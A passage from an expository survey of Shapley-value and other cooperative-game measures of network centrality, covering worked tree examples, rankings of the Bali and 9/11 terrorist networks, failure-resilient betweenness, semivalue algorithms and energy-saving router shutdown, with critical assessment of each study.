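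Their example is a chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 with an extra link from 5 to 3. With v(S) = |S|², node 3 scores highest, at 1.9, and node 4 scores 1.63. Two links lead into node 3, but longer paths end at node 4. If v(S) is |S|¹⁰ instead, long paths are worth so much more that node 4 scores highest.

Del Pozo and colleagues let the user choose a number α between 0 and 1. When α = 0, the last node on a path gets all the credit, and when α = 1, every node on the path gets an equal share. In the two-node example, α = ½ would give a third of the credit to a and two thirds to b. Like Gómez and colleagues, Del Pozo and colleagues then subtract the ordinary Shapley value.

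Tarkowski and colleagues object that no choice of α favours the start of a path, which is what someone looking for the best place to release a message would need. Favouring the end suits someone looking for the person most likely to hear it. Reversing every link solves the problem, but the user has to know to do it. Tarkowski and colleagues also find the construction convoluted and know of no fast method for computing either measure.

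### Counting the paths a node can break

Grofman and Owen connected centrality with cooperative games in 1982, two decades before Gómez and colleagues. They treated every path in a directed network as a winning coalition. A node has a swing in a path if removing it leaves the path's other nodes unable to connect the same two ends. A node's score is its share of all swings, just as a voter's Banzhaf index can be defined as the voter's share of the cases in which one vote decides the outcome. The ends of a path always have a swing, so one version of the measure leaves them out.

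A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so every node between them has a swing. That version therefore gives the same result as betweenness. B and C have betweenness scores of 3 and 5 in the example tree, so they get 3/8 and 5/8 of the swings, and the other nodes get none. The measures can differ on networks with cycles, because betweenness counts only the shortest paths.

Tarkowski and colleagues call the connection with the Banzhaf index slightly forced. They argue that counting the paths that depend on a node is a sensible measure in its own right, and that the comparison with voting adds no insight. The tree example supports their argument, because on a tree the measure gives the same ranking as one that needs no game theory. The measure also has no separate value function that a user could change to suit the purpose of the network.

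### Databases that combine only through meetings

Ackölf and Sparks (2026), in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, applied Myerson's idea to seven semiconductor databases. The databases are the players, and they contain calculated band gaps, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity. The value of a set of databases is how well it helps a program rank seven families of materials early in a series of measurements, where a completely correct ranking scores 1. The score was 0.695 with no databases, 0.737 with all seven and 0.851 with the best three.

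Two of the databases, both from a provider called SNUMAT, ranked the families identically, so they had the same Shapley value, 0.054. Ackölf and Sparks then allowed databases to combine only through "meetings", which Myerson had added to his earlier theory of links. A meeting takes place when all its members are in the coalition. Each provider's databases shared one meeting, and three of the more advanced databases, each from a different provider, shared another. With this restriction, one SNUMAT database scored 0.063 and the other 0.028. Both gave the same information about the ranking, so the difference comes entirely from their positions in the network.

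The database with the additional meeting scored lower. Because the game isn't superadditive, a new connection can hurt the players it joins. Here the extra meeting merges the providers' databases into one large pool, and large pools did worse than small ones.

The application works as an illustration, but the evidence is weak. The scores come from only ten repetitions, and Ackölf and Sparks treat the intervals around them as descriptive. They also chose the meetings themselves, based on who produced each database. Adding up the worths of separate groups makes less sense here than for people who earn separate payoffs, because all the groups help with the same ranking and two of them may correct the same mistake. Ackölf and Sparks therefore tried counting only the best group, and the order of the databases changed in the same way.

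## Finding key members of covert networks

Members of a covert network try to hide who they are and whom they know. An investigator who can watch only a few of them must decide which ones matter most, and the number of known contacts may be a poor guide. Researchers at Tilburg University have ranked members of terrorist networks using cooperative games in which, as in Myerson's, a coalition's worth depends on whether its members can communicate. Myerson adds up the worths of a disconnected coalition's parts, but in the first Tilburg game such a coalition is worth nothing.

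### All or nothing

These games build on the connectivity game, which Amer and Giménez proposed in 2004. A coalition is worth 1 if it is connected and 0 if it isn't. A single node counts as connected. In the example tree, {B, C, D} is worth 1 and {A, C, D} is worth 0.

The Shapley value is −0.067 for A, 0.433 for B, 0.600 for C and 0.017 each for D and E. A's value is negative because A can disconnect a coalition by joining it. A adds 1 when it arrives first, which happens in 1/5 of the orders. It subtracts 1 when it joins a connected coalition that doesn't include B, such as {C, D}, which happens in 4/15 of the orders. In the rest, A makes no difference, so its average is 1/5 − 4/15 = −1/15. D's value is slightly higher because its only neighbour, C, belongs to more of the connected coalitions than B does.

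The scores would be the same if single nodes were worth 0. The two versions differ by a game in which only single nodes have any worth. In that game, all nodes are interchangeable and the whole network is worth 0, so every node's Shapley value is 0.

### The Bali bombing and the 9/11 hijackers

Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage (2013), in *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks*, kept the rule that a disconnected coalition is worth 0 but allowed a connected one to have any worth. This lets an analyst include information about the members and their contacts. An earlier version, *Game Theoretic Centrality Analysis of Terrorist Networks* (2011), gives financial means and bomb-building skills as examples. Lindelauf and colleagues applied the method to the networks behind the 2002 Bali bombing by the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah and al-Qaeda's attack of September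 11, 2001.

Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues (2013) report in *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* that, for the Bali bombing network, the value of a connected coalition is its number of links divided by their total weight. A link's weight reflects how often the two people were in contact, so frequent contact lowers a coalition's value, possibly because a cell whose members are often in touch is easier to detect.

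This can change the ranking a good deal. Suppose A and B in the example tree are in touch once a week, and every other linked pair four times a week. The scores are then 0.046 for A, 0.171 for B, 0.150 for C and −0.029 each for D and E. B overtakes C, and A rises from last place to third, because {A, B} is now worth four times as much as any other linked pair.

According to Michalak and colleagues, Lindelauf and colleagues argued that their Shapley value ranking identified the key people in the Bali attack better than degree, closeness or betweenness did. Their evidence includes two men whom the classical measures rank low. Azahari bin Husin, the bomb expert and supposed "brain" of the operation, was in the top five of their ranking, and Feri, the suicide bomber, was third.

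Both men were clearly important to the attack, but two cases are a weak test, especially when the researchers already knew who had done what. The comparison also gives the Shapley value more information than the classical measures. Degree, closeness and betweenness in their usual forms ignore how often people are in touch. *Math helps to find terrorists*, in the Tilburg University magazine Univers, reported that the researchers also used personal information in both cases, such as attendance at meetings and training camps and signs of radicalization. A classical measure with the same information might also have ranked the two men higher.

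Valdis Krebs compiled the 9/11 network from public sources. It contains the 19 hijackers and, by Michalak and colleagues' count, 32 links. Lindelauf and colleagues' top five were Abdul Aziz Al-Omari, Hamza Alghamdi, Waleed Alshehri, Hani Hanjour and Marwan Al-Shehhi. Hanjour and Al-Shehhi were two of the four pilots. Mohamed Atta, another pilot and widely regarded as a ringleader, came sixth.

Michalak and colleagues then scored a larger version of the network that includes accomplices and has 36 people and 125 links. Zacarias Moussaoui came first, followed by Al-Omari, Atta, Waleed Alshehri and Nawaf Alhazmi. Only Al-Omari and Waleed Alshehri stayed in the top five. A hijacker's rank therefore depends heavily on whom the analyst includes in the network, which is rarely clear during an investigation.

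### Why the scores are hard to compute

Michalak and colleagues proved that computing the Shapley value is #P-hard even in the plain connectivity game. This means that a fast method for computing it would give fast methods for every problem in #P, the class of counting problems in which a computer can quickly check whether any given item should count.

The proof first shows that counting the connected coalitions in a network is #P-complete, and then that anyone who could compute Shapley values quickly could also do this count. Suppose an isolated node is added to the network. It lowers a coalition's value by 1 whenever it joins a connected coalition of the original nodes, so its Shapley value is a weighted sum of the numbers of connected coalitions of each size. Adding more isolated nodes changes the weights. Repeating this enough times gives as many equations as there are unknown counts,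 and the equations are easy to solve.

This result concerns networks in general, and the problem is much easier for some kinds. *Efficiently computing the Shapley value of connectivity games in low-treewidth graphs* (Van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers, 2023) deals with networks whose structure is close to a tree's.

For other networks, Michalak and colleagues' exact method goes through only the connected coalitions, as the algorithm for the Myerson value does. This took 38 minutes on 16 processor cores for the network of 36 people, which has roughly 400 million connected coalitions. Michalak and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose method would have taken weeks.

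### Sampling random orders

Larger networks require an estimate, usually made by sampling random orders of arrival, as Suri and Narahari did for co-authors. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the connectivity game on the example tree, A's marginal contribution is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the standard error of A's estimated score after r orders is 0.68/√r. This is 0.068 after 100 orders, about as large as the score itself, and 0.0068 after 10,000.

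One way to reduce the error is to put each node in every position equally often. To estimate A's score, a program divides the random orders into five equal groups. In the first group, it swaps A with whichever node is first in each order. In the second group, it swaps A with the node in second place, and so on. A then takes each position in exactly 1/5 of the orders instead of roughly 1/5. In this example, this cuts the standard error by about half for the same number of orders. But the estimated scores no longer add up exactly to the worth of the whole network, because each node has its own set of rearranged orders.

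Michalak and colleagues sample coalitions instead of orders. Their program picks a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. If the coalition is connected, the program finds the members whose departure would disconnect it and the outsiders who have no link to it; otherwise it moves on to the next one. This is enough to update every node's score at once. On the network of 36 people, the largest error after four seconds was 0.029% of the worth of the whole network, compared with more than 0.2% for sampling orders.

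For an investigator, the order of the top few names matters more than their exact scores. On random networks of 24 nodes, the program took about a quarter of a second to rank the top five with at most one error, at a 75% confidence level, while the exact method took 72 seconds.

### Letting the largest part count

The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the importance of connection. If 18 hijackers could all communicate and a 19th had no contact with any of them, the rule would give the group of 19 a value of 0, although the 18 could still carry out an attack. *Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014) therefore changes the rule so that a disconnected coalition has the same value as its most effective connected part.

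A connected coalition of two or more people is worth the sum of its members' personal weights, multiplied by the weight of its strongest link. A person alone is worth 0. Adding a person never lowers a coalition's worth, so no score can be negative.

If all the weights in the example tree are 1, a coalition is worth the size of its largest connected part, provided that part has at least two nodes. The scores are 0.67 for A, 1.25 for B, 1.92 for C and 0.58 each for D and E. A now ranks above D and E, whereas it came last in the connectivity game. D and E compete with each other and with B to be C's partner, while A can partner with B even when C is absent. Adding A also no longer lowers a coalition's value when B is missing.

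Husslage and colleagues then gave each 9/11 hijacker a personal weight from 1 to 4, based on information in the 9/11 Commission's report such as affiliations and attendance at training camps. They gave every link a weight of 1. Atta now came first, followed by Ziad Jarrah (the fourth pilot), Al-Shehhi, Alhazmi and Hanjour, which put all four pilots in the top five.

The weights account for much of this apparent success. Only five hijackers have weights above 1. Four of them take the top four places, and the fifth, Khalid Al-Mihdhar, comes sixth. *Group Vitality Indices* (Kucharczuk and Skibski, 2026) lists how many links each hijacker has in what appears to be the same network, with 33 links. Multiplying each hijacker's number of links by his personal weight gives a simple score that needs no game theory.

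| Hijacker | Links | Personal weight | Links × weight | Rank in Lindelauf and colleagues | Rank in Husslage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed Atta | 5 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Ziad Jarrah | 5 | 4 | 20 | 7 or lower | 2 |
| Marwan Al-Shehhi | 6 | 3 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Nawaf Alhazmi | 7 | 2 | 14 | 7 or lower | 4 |
| Hani Hanjour | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Khalid Al-Mihdhar | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 or lower | 6 |
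| Abdul Aziz Al-Omari | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Hamza Alghamdi | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Waleed Alshehri | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The simple score ranks the same four men highest, with Atta and Jarrah tied for first. Hanjour ties for fifth with Al-Mihdhar and Hamza Alghamdi. The Shapley value therefore adds very little here to a count of links and an expert's opinion of each person when choosing whom to watch.

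### Missing links and uncertain weights

An agency never knows all the links in a covert network, and some of those it records may be wrong. Husslage and colleagues tested how much such errors affect their top five. In 1,000 simulations, they randomly added or deleted up to 4 links. In another 1,000, they picked four hijackers at random and gave each a new personal weight between 1 and 4. Finally, they raised the weight of each of the 33 links from 1 to 4, one link at a time.

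They measured the change by adding up penalties for everyone who left or entered the top five. The penalty for leaving ranges from 1 for the top-ranked person to 1/5 for the fifth, and the penalty for entering ranges from 1/14 for the sixth-ranked person to 1 for the last. The smallest possible change, replacing the fifth person with the sixth, is therefore about 0.27. A random ranking gives 4.18 on average.

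- When links changed, the top five stayed the same in half of the simulations, and only one person left in another quarter.
- When personal weights changed, one person was different in almost three quarters of the simulations, and in most of the others no more than two were.
- When one link became stronger, at most one person changed in half of the cases, but the rest varied more. One case scored worse than a random ranking.

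In the worst case, strengthening the link between Satam Suqami and Wail Alshehri, the two lowest-ranked hijackers, moved both into the top five. This happened because the value function multiplies the weights of all of a coalition's members by the weight of its strongest link, so any connected coalition that includes these two becomes worth four times as much. An analyst who overestimates the importance of one phone call could therefore send surveillance teams after the wrong people. Using the average link weight instead of the highest would reduce the effect.

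Husslage and colleagues conclude that the ranking is robust to small changes in the data. This is mostly true for the top five, but people ranked lower can move a long way. In an example with four links removed, the only change in the top five was that Al-Mihdhar replaced Hanjour, but Al-Omari, whom Lindelauf and colleagues had ranked first, fell from 7th place to last.

The simulations also assume that errors are random, but the missing links are likely to belong to the people best at hiding them, who may be the people an agency most wants to find. A stable ranking can also be inaccurate. For example, a ranking by personal weight alone would not change when links went missing, even if every weight were wrong.

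### Attachment centrality

Skibski and colleagues took another approach to connection, first published in 2016. They asked what conditions a measure of it should meet, and found that exactly one measure meets these four:

- *Locality.* A node's score depends only on the connected part of the network it belongs to. A separate group elsewhere has no effect on who holds this one together.
- *Normalization.* Scores range from 0 for an isolated node to n − 1 for the centre of a star with n nodes. Degree, closeness and betweenness also have their lowest and highest values in these two positions.
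- *Fairness.* A new link changes the scores of its two ends by the same amount, as in Myerson's theory.
- *Gain-loss.* A new link in a connected network leaves the sum of the scores unchanged, so if some nodes gain, others must lose.

The measure is attachment centrality, the Shapley value of the game

v(S) = 2 · (|S| − the number of connected parts of S).

A node that joins a coalition adds 2 to its value for each separate part it has a link to. If the nodes of the example tree arrive in the order D, A, C, B, E, D and A add nothing. C adds 2 by linking to D, B adds 4 by connecting A to the part that contains C and D, and E adds 2. A node without links to the coalition leaves the value unchanged, whereas in the connectivity game it can lower the value.

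On a tree, the only path between two neighbours of a node runs through that node, so they cannot be in the same part before it arrives. Each neighbour arrives before the node in half of the orders, so the node earns 1 per neighbour on average and its score equals its degree. In a network with cycles, some links are redundant. A triangle is worth 2 · (3 − 1) = 4, so each corner scores 4/3, although its degree is 2.

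A link between D and E in the example tree would create such a triangle. D and E would each rise from 1 to 4/3, and C would fall from 3 to 7/3, because D and E could reach each other without C. A and B would keep their scores, and the total would still be 8.

Gain-loss is the easiest of the four conditions to dispute, and degree violates it. Skibski and colleagues defend it by imagining a node whose removal would split a network in two. If somebody adds a link between the two halves, the nodes at the ends of the new link become more important and the original node becomes less important. This makes sense if the nodes share the single task of keeping the network together. But it means that the scores don't measure how hard a network is to break up. For example, 19 people who all know each other have the same total score, 36, as 19 people connected in a tree.

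Despite its new conditions, the measure is also closely related to older work. In the overhead game of Gómez and colleagues, each separate group in a coalition lowers the coalition's worth by 1. Adding 1 to that worth for each member and then doubling the result gives the attachment game. Every node's Shapley value therefore rises by 1 and is then doubled, so the two games rank the nodes of any network in the same order.

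### Which two hijackers to remove

Kucharczuk and Skibski applied attachment centrality to the network of 19 hijackers. Hamza Alghamdi scored highest, at 3.32, followed by Hanjour at 3.00, Alhazmi at 2.73 and Al-Shehhi at 2.59. Al-Omari and Waleed Alshehri shared fifth place at 2.33 with only three links each, ahead of Jarrah and Atta, who had five. A node scores 2 · (1/2 + 2/3) = 7/3 ≈ 2.33 if it connects one neighbour on one side to two linked neighbours on the other. Al-Omari and Waleed Alshehri seem to have been in such positions, which would also explain why they ranked so high in the connectivity game.

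Kucharczuk and Skibski also looked for the pair whose removal would most disrupt the network. They scored a group by taking one member's score, removing that member, and adding the next member's score in the network that remains. The highest-scoring pair was Hamza Alghamdi and Al-Shehhi, with 6.33. This is more than the sum of their separate scores, 5.91, because Al-Shehhi's score rises to 3.01 once Alghamdi is removed. Removing both men cuts off Fayez Ahmed and Mohand Alshehri from the rest of the network.

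Hanjour ranks second individually, but the pair whose removal would cut the most links is Alhazmi and Al-Shehhi, with 7 + 6 = 13. No other pair reaches 13, because Alhazmi is linked to both Hamza Alghamdi and Hanjour, and a link between the two members of a pair counts only once.

Alghamdi, Al-Shehhi and the two men their arrest would have cut off were all on United Airlines Flight 175. Arresting the pair would have disrupted the network only in a narrow sense, because it would have removed that team's pilot but left the other three teams with all their members. An agency that wanted to stop as many of the hijackings as possible would need a value function that counts the teams still able to act, and would probably choose two pilots from different planes.

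Exact scores are feasible for 19 people, but computing attachment centrality is #P-complete in general, and fast methods are known only for a narrow class of networks. Kucharczuk and Skibski therefore provide a sampling method. For single nodes, it samples random orders as before and tracks the connected parts as it adds each node.

For a group, each time a member arrives, the program calculates how much the coalition would lose if all the group members present left, and divides this by their number. Take the pair {B, C} in the example tree and the order D, A, C, B, E. When C arrives, the coalition is worth 2 and would be worth 0 without C, so the program records 2. When B arrives, the coalition is worth 6 and would be worth 0 without B and C, so the program records 6/2 = 3. These add up to 5 for this order. The average over all orders is 4, the number of links that would disappear with B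 and C.

### Testing a ranking after the attack

The researchers in the Bali and 9/11 studies already knew how the plots had ended when they ranked the members. Hamers, Lindelauf and Husslage, in *Analysing ISIS Zerkani Network using the Shapley Value*, later used two games of this kind to study the network behind the Paris attack of November 2015 and the Brussels attack of March 2016, also in retrospect. Hindsight makes it easy to find a sense in which a highly ranked person was important. Azahari built bombs, Feri carried one, and Atta led the hijackers, so a ranking that puts any of them near the top looks right.

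A stricter test would first define importance. If it means leadership, specialists could rate each member's role from court records without seeing the scores. The network should include only the links and personal details that an agency had before the attack. Husslage and colleagues' weights don't meet this requirement because they draw on the 9/11 Commission's report, which was published almost three years after the attack. The test should also cover many plots, including failed ones, and compare the Shapley value with simple scores such as links multiplied by weight.

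If a person's importance means how much the network would struggle without them, it has to be tested against arrests. Moussaoui, who ranked first among the 36 people, had been in custody since August 2001, and the attack went ahead without him. This shows that a top score in a reconstructed network doesn't prove that removing the person would have stopped the plot, though one case can't refute a measure, and the links in the network may date from before his arrest. Comparing many arrests would be more informative, but agencies don't choose their targets at random, and a plot may collapse after an arrest because the suspect talked or the others panicked.

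The 9/11 networks contain only hijackers and their suspected accomplices, but an agency's surveillance files also include relatives, landlords and colleagues who know nothing of any plot. Some of these people will connect others who otherwise have no contact, and a game based only on links would give them a high score. Koschade (2006), in *A Social Network Analysis of Jemaah Islamiyah*, quotes the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood, who calls network analysis a useful way of "structuring knowledge" and says that ideally it could also improve prediction. To test prediction, researchers would have to rank everyone in an agency's file, including the innocent, and count how many of the highest-ranked people had any part in a plot.

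## Protecting a network when several nodes fail at once

If only one node in a power grid or computer network will fail, ordinary betweenness is a reasonable guide to which node to protect, because it counts the shortest paths that the failure would break. But one event can disable many nodes. Szczepański, Michalak and Rahwan (2012), in *A New Approach to Betweenness Centrality Based on the Shapley Value*, give the example of the Japanese power grids that the 2011 tsunami destroyed. When several nodes fail together, saving one of them does little good if the paths through it also run through the others.

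Szczepański's thesis describes the problem in terms of spyware that monitors the messages passing through infected computers. An administrator who has time to clean only one computer faces the same problem as with the moles in the delivery network, except that nobody knows how many computers are infected.

### Group betweenness

The value function here is group betweenness. For each pair of nodes outside a coalition, it takes the fraction of the shortest paths between them that pass through at least one member. The coalition's worth is the sum of these fractions.

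In the example tree, {C} is worth 5 because C lies between five pairs of nodes (A–D, A–E, B–D, B–E and D–E). Adding B lowers the value to 3. B doesn't break any path that C hasn't already broken, and B's own paths to D and E no longer count because B is inside the coalition. B's marginal contribution to {C} is therefore −2.

The Shapley value is additive, so each path can be treated as a separate game. Suppose two nodes have a single shortest path between them, and let m be the number of nodes on it, including both ends. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least one inner node and neither end, and 0 otherwise.

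- An inner node adds 1 only if it arrives before all the other nodes on the path. This happens with probability 1/m.
- An end subtracts 1 if at least one inner node is already there and the other end isn't. The other end arrives later in half of all orders, but in 1/m of all orders this end is the very first to arrive and has nothing to break. The average loss is therefore 1/2 − 1/m.

On the four-node path from A to D, B and C gain 1/4 each, and A and D lose 1/4 each. If the endpoints are neighbours, the path has only two nodes and they lose nothing.

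| Node | Betweenness | Gains as an inner node | Losses as an end | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | −0.667 |
| B | 3 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 1.5 | 0.167 | 1.333 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.583 | −0.583 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.583 | −0.583 |

If two nodes have several equally short paths between them, each path counts for an equal fraction. Opposite corners of a square have two shortest paths, one through each of the other corners. Those two corners gain half of 1/3 each, and the ends lose 1/6 each, as they would with a single path. In a connected network, the Shapley value of node i is therefore

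φᵢ = Σ p(i; s, t) / m(s, t) − Σ ( 1/2 − 1/m(s, i) ).

The first sum runs over all pairs s, t of other nodes, and p(i; s, t) is the fraction of the shortest paths between them that pass through i. The second sum runs over all other nodes s. Here m is the number of nodes on a shortest path, which is one more than the number of links, although Szczepański and colleagues call it the distance. If links have different lengths, equally short paths can have different numbers of nodes, so each path needs its own m.

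The first sum is betweenness with less weight on long paths, and the second resembles closeness, because a node loses less when the others are nearby. The second sum is why D ranks above A, although both have a betweenness of 0. In a larger example from the 2012 paper, two nodes each have a betweenness of 98, but one of them shares many of its paths with a third node. The node that shares its paths has a Shapley value of 16.08, compared with 18.2 for the other.

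### Why the scores add up to zero

The gains on a path of m nodes add up to (m − 2)/m, and the two losses together cancel them exactly. Efficiency gives the same result, since the set of all nodes leaves no pair outside it and is therefore worth 0. Outlying nodes such as A are never inside a path, so they can only lose.

A's score is negative because group betweenness counts only broken connections between surviving nodes, so A's own connections drop out of the count when it fails. The negative score doesn't mean that the network would be better off without A. If a path also counted as broken when one of its ends failed, each of the m nodes on it would gain 1/m, which is exactly 1/2 more than an end gets now. Every node is an end for n − 1 pairs, so every score would rise by (n − 1)/2 and the ranking would stay the same. In the tree, the scores would become 1.333, 2.5, 3.333, 1.417 and 1.417.

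The scores in the tree are also exactly half the centralities in the messages game of Gómez and colleagues. This holds on any tree, because both measures divide the credit for connecting a pair equally among the nodes on the path between them. It may not hold on networks with cycles, because the Myerson value also gives credit for longer routes.

### How many nodes will fail

Szczepański also applies the measure to banks, where a crisis can hit many institutions at once and regulators want to know which ones matter most. He objects that the Shapley value treats all banks failing at once as just as likely as a single bank failing. The same three researchers therefore extended the method to all semivalues in *Efficient algorithms for game-theoretic betweenness centrality* (2016). The weight β(k) is then the probability that k other nodes have also failed. The average marginal contributions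 for the tree are as follows.

| Node | No others failed | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.25 | −1.33 | −0.75 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1.75 | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1.17 | −0.75 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −1 | −1.17 | −0.75 | 0 |

The first column is ordinary betweenness, and the average of each row is the Shapley value. An operator who expects one or two failures can put all the weight on the first two columns.

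The weight β(k − 1) should be proportional to k times the probability of k failures, because a given node is more likely to be among the failed nodes when more of them fail. Suppose that either one node or ten nodes fail, with equal probability. Any given node is then ten times as likely to fail in a group of ten as to fail alone, so β(9) should be 10/11 and β(0) should be 1/11. Szczepański's thesis would give each a weight of 1/2.

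This correction also weakens his objection to the Shapley value, whose equal weights fit a network in which the probability of k failures is proportional to 1/k. In such a network, a single failure is n times as likely as the failure of all n nodes.

The problem doesn't arise if nodes fail independently, each with probability p, because one failure then doesn't change the probability of the others. An inner node of a path gains (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹, the probability that all the other nodes on the path still work, and an end node loses (1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹. With p = ½, the resulting score is the Banzhaf index. With p = 0.1, C scores 3.80 in the tree and B scores 2.09, much closer to their betweenness than the Shapley values are.

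No semivalue can model the tsunami, though, because semivalues give equal weight to all coalitions of the same size, while a tsunami disables stations along the same stretch of coast. An operator who knows which nodes are likely to fail together should average over those groups instead.

### Computing the scores

The standard algorithm for betweenness, which Brandes published in 2001, starts from one node and moves outwards, counting the shortest paths to every other node. It then works back from the farthest nodes, adding up the fraction of paths that run through each node. Repeating this from every starting node takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of links. The Shapley version counts 1/m instead of 1 for each path and subtracts the losses at the ends, so its running time is of the same order.

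When links have different lengths, the program must also record how many nodes each shortest path contains, which multiplies the main part of the running time by up to n. Szczepański compared the algorithms with a method that samples random orders of arrival.

| Network | Nodes | Shapley value | General semivalue | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 | 1.2 seconds | 12.4 minutes | 45 hours for a 10% error |
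| E-mail contacts | 1,133 | 3.6 seconds | 1.1 hours | 40 hours for a 15% error |
| Random, with link lengths | 200 | 16 seconds | 48 minutes | 4 hours for a 10% error |
| Roundworm neurons, with link lengths | 297 | 45 seconds | 4 hours | – |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because it averages each node's error as a percentage of its score. The scores add up to zero, so some are probably close to zero, and even a tiny error in one of those is a large percentage of the score.

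The semivalue takes so much longer because the program repeats the whole calculation for every possible number of failures. This repetition seems unnecessary, because the gain and loss on a path depend only on m and the number of failures. A program could first average them over the number of failures for each m, then go through the network once. Any semivalue would then take about as long as the Shapley value on a network of this size.

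### Simulated failures

To test the measure, Szczepański generated 30 random networks of 160 nodes, in which a few nodes had many links. For each range of failure sizes, he simulated 5,000 failures, each exposing a random set of nodes. Some exposed nodes survived because they had protection, which depended on their rank. Under one strategy, the node ranked r survived with probability 1/r². Under the other, the top 10% always survived. He then summed 1/distance over all pairs of remaining nodes, so a higher total means a better-connected network.

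The semivalue was compared only with ordinary betweenness. The two rankings did equally well when few nodes could fail, as expected, because the semivalue is then nearly the same as betweenness. With larger failures, the semivalue did only very slightly better. In the simulations with at least 30 exposed nodes, its advantage was a little over 0.0007 under the first strategy and less than 0.00007 under the second. Szczepański calls the connectedness score an average, although his formula is a sum. An average would be around 0.5 for an intact network of this density, so even the larger advantage is well under 1%. If the score is a sum, the relative advantage is smaller still. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index gave almost the same results.

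A likely reason for the smaller advantage under the second strategy is that the order within the top 16 does not matter there, while it matters a great deal under the first. Szczepański instead attributes the difference to the two rankings agreeing more at the top than in the middle or at the bottom. That is less likely, because the first strategy hardly protects the middle and bottom either. Its probabilities, 1/r², add up to about 1.64 nodes, and the top 16 places account for 97% of that.

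The test also evaluates the rankings by distances, while the value function counts broken shortest paths. Breaking a shortest path may add only one step to the distance if there is a detour. On 160 nodes, it would have been easy to use the total of inverse distances as the value function and estimate those scores by sampling. This would show whether group betweenness is the right choice.

### A general method for semivalues

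Szczepański, Tarkowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Semivalues for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, looked for a feature that the fast methods for degree, closeness and betweenness share. Tarkowski, Szczepański and colleagues (2018) expanded the work in a paper with the same title. They describe a value function using a list of items, each with a fixed value. A node can add an item to a coalition, remove it for good, or have no effect on it.

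| Value function | Item | A node adds the item if | A node removes the item if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group degree | A node | It is a neighbour of that node | It is that node |
| Group betweenness | A shortest path | It is inside the path | It is an end of the path |
| Group closeness | A node u and a distance d | Its distance from u is d | Its distance from u is less than d |

A coalition's worth is the total value of the items that at least one member adds and no member removes. This total may be multiplied by a factor that depends on the coalition's size, for instance to get an average per member.

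Every semivalue of such a game takes polynomial time to compute if two conditions hold. First, the items must fall into a polynomial number of groups. Items in the same group must have the same value and, for each coalition size, must match in how many coalitions contain them and in how many leave them untouched. The number of items can be exponential, as it sometimes is for shortest paths. Second, it must take polynomial time to compute these values and counts, along with how many items in each group a given node adds or removes.

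The program can then count coalitions instead of listing them. For example, if a path has m nodes, C(n − m, k) coalitions of size k contain none of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An inner node of the path adds the path to each of these coalitions when it joins. With this method, computing a node's score takes time proportional to n² if the score is based on degree and n³ if it is based on closeness or betweenness. The connectivity games used for covert networks almost certainly don't meet the conditions, because computing their Shapley values is #P-hard.

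Some details of the 2018 version need correcting. Its Shapley values for group betweenness on a five-node network add up to −2.13 instead of 0. It also puts all shortest paths between the same two nodes in one group, which fails when links have different lengths and the paths contain different numbers of nodes.

A third mistake affects value functions with a size factor, because the formula counts some coalitions that already contain the node being scored. For example, in a network of just two linked nodes, a and b, where a group's value is its group degree divided by its number of members, {b} is worth 1 and {a, b} is worth 0. Node a's marginal contribution to {b} is therefore −1, but the formula gives −1.5. All three mistakes are easy to fix for the measures in the paper and don't affect its main conclusion about those measures.

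### Switching off routers to save energy

An operator may also want to know which nodes a network can do without. Bianzino, Chaudet and colleagues (2011), in *The Green-Game*, used Shapley values to choose routers to switch off when traffic is light. They defined a coalition's value as the traffic it can carry, rather than its group betweenness. This is the total traffic between all pairs of members that are connected within the coalition.

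The Shapley value gives credit to nodes on backup routes. Suppose all the traffic, 1 unit, goes from i to j, and there are two routes, one through A and a longer one through B and C. The Shapley values are 23/60 each for i and j, 8/60 for A, and 3/60 each for B and C. Ordinary betweenness would give B and C nothing for this pair.

Bianzino and colleagues tested the method on part of an internet provider's network, with eight access nodes, a gateway to the rest of the internet, and 13 transit nodes that the operator could switch off. They ignored routes of more than seven links to keep the calculation manageable. They considered the transit nodes in order from the lowest Shapley value to the highest, and switched each one off if the remaining network could still carry all the traffic. They compared this ranking with two others, one by how much traffic each node normally carries and one by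 Shapley values that assume equal traffic between all pairs.

| Ranking | Stop at the first node that must stay on | Skip one such gap in the list | Go through the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, real traffic | 10.85% | 22.47% | 29.40% |
| Shapley value, equal traffic | 0% | 13.43% | 18.88% |
| Traffic carried | 10.85% | 16.27% | 29.40% |

The figures are percentages of energy saved, and 29.40% is the highest possible. If the operator checks every node, ranking nodes by a simple count of traffic therefore saves as much energy as ranking them by the Shapley value. The Shapley ranking only reaches those savings sooner. When traffic is equal, it has a correlation of 0.97 with betweenness, so most of what the Shapley value adds to betweenness on this network comes from the traffic data.

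The Shapley ranking caused less congestion than the other two. Bianzino and colleagues switched off three nodes according to each ranking and rerouted the traffic. With the Shapley ranking and real traffic, they saved 17.05% of the energy, and the busiest link was no busier than before. Each of the other rankings saved slightly less and pushed some links above 90% of their capacity. When the traffic was spread more evenly, the Shapley ranking still saved between about 16% and 17%. *Enabling Sleep Mode in Backbone IP-Networks* later applied the idea to links instead of nodes, again using a score that combines the shape of the network with its traffic.

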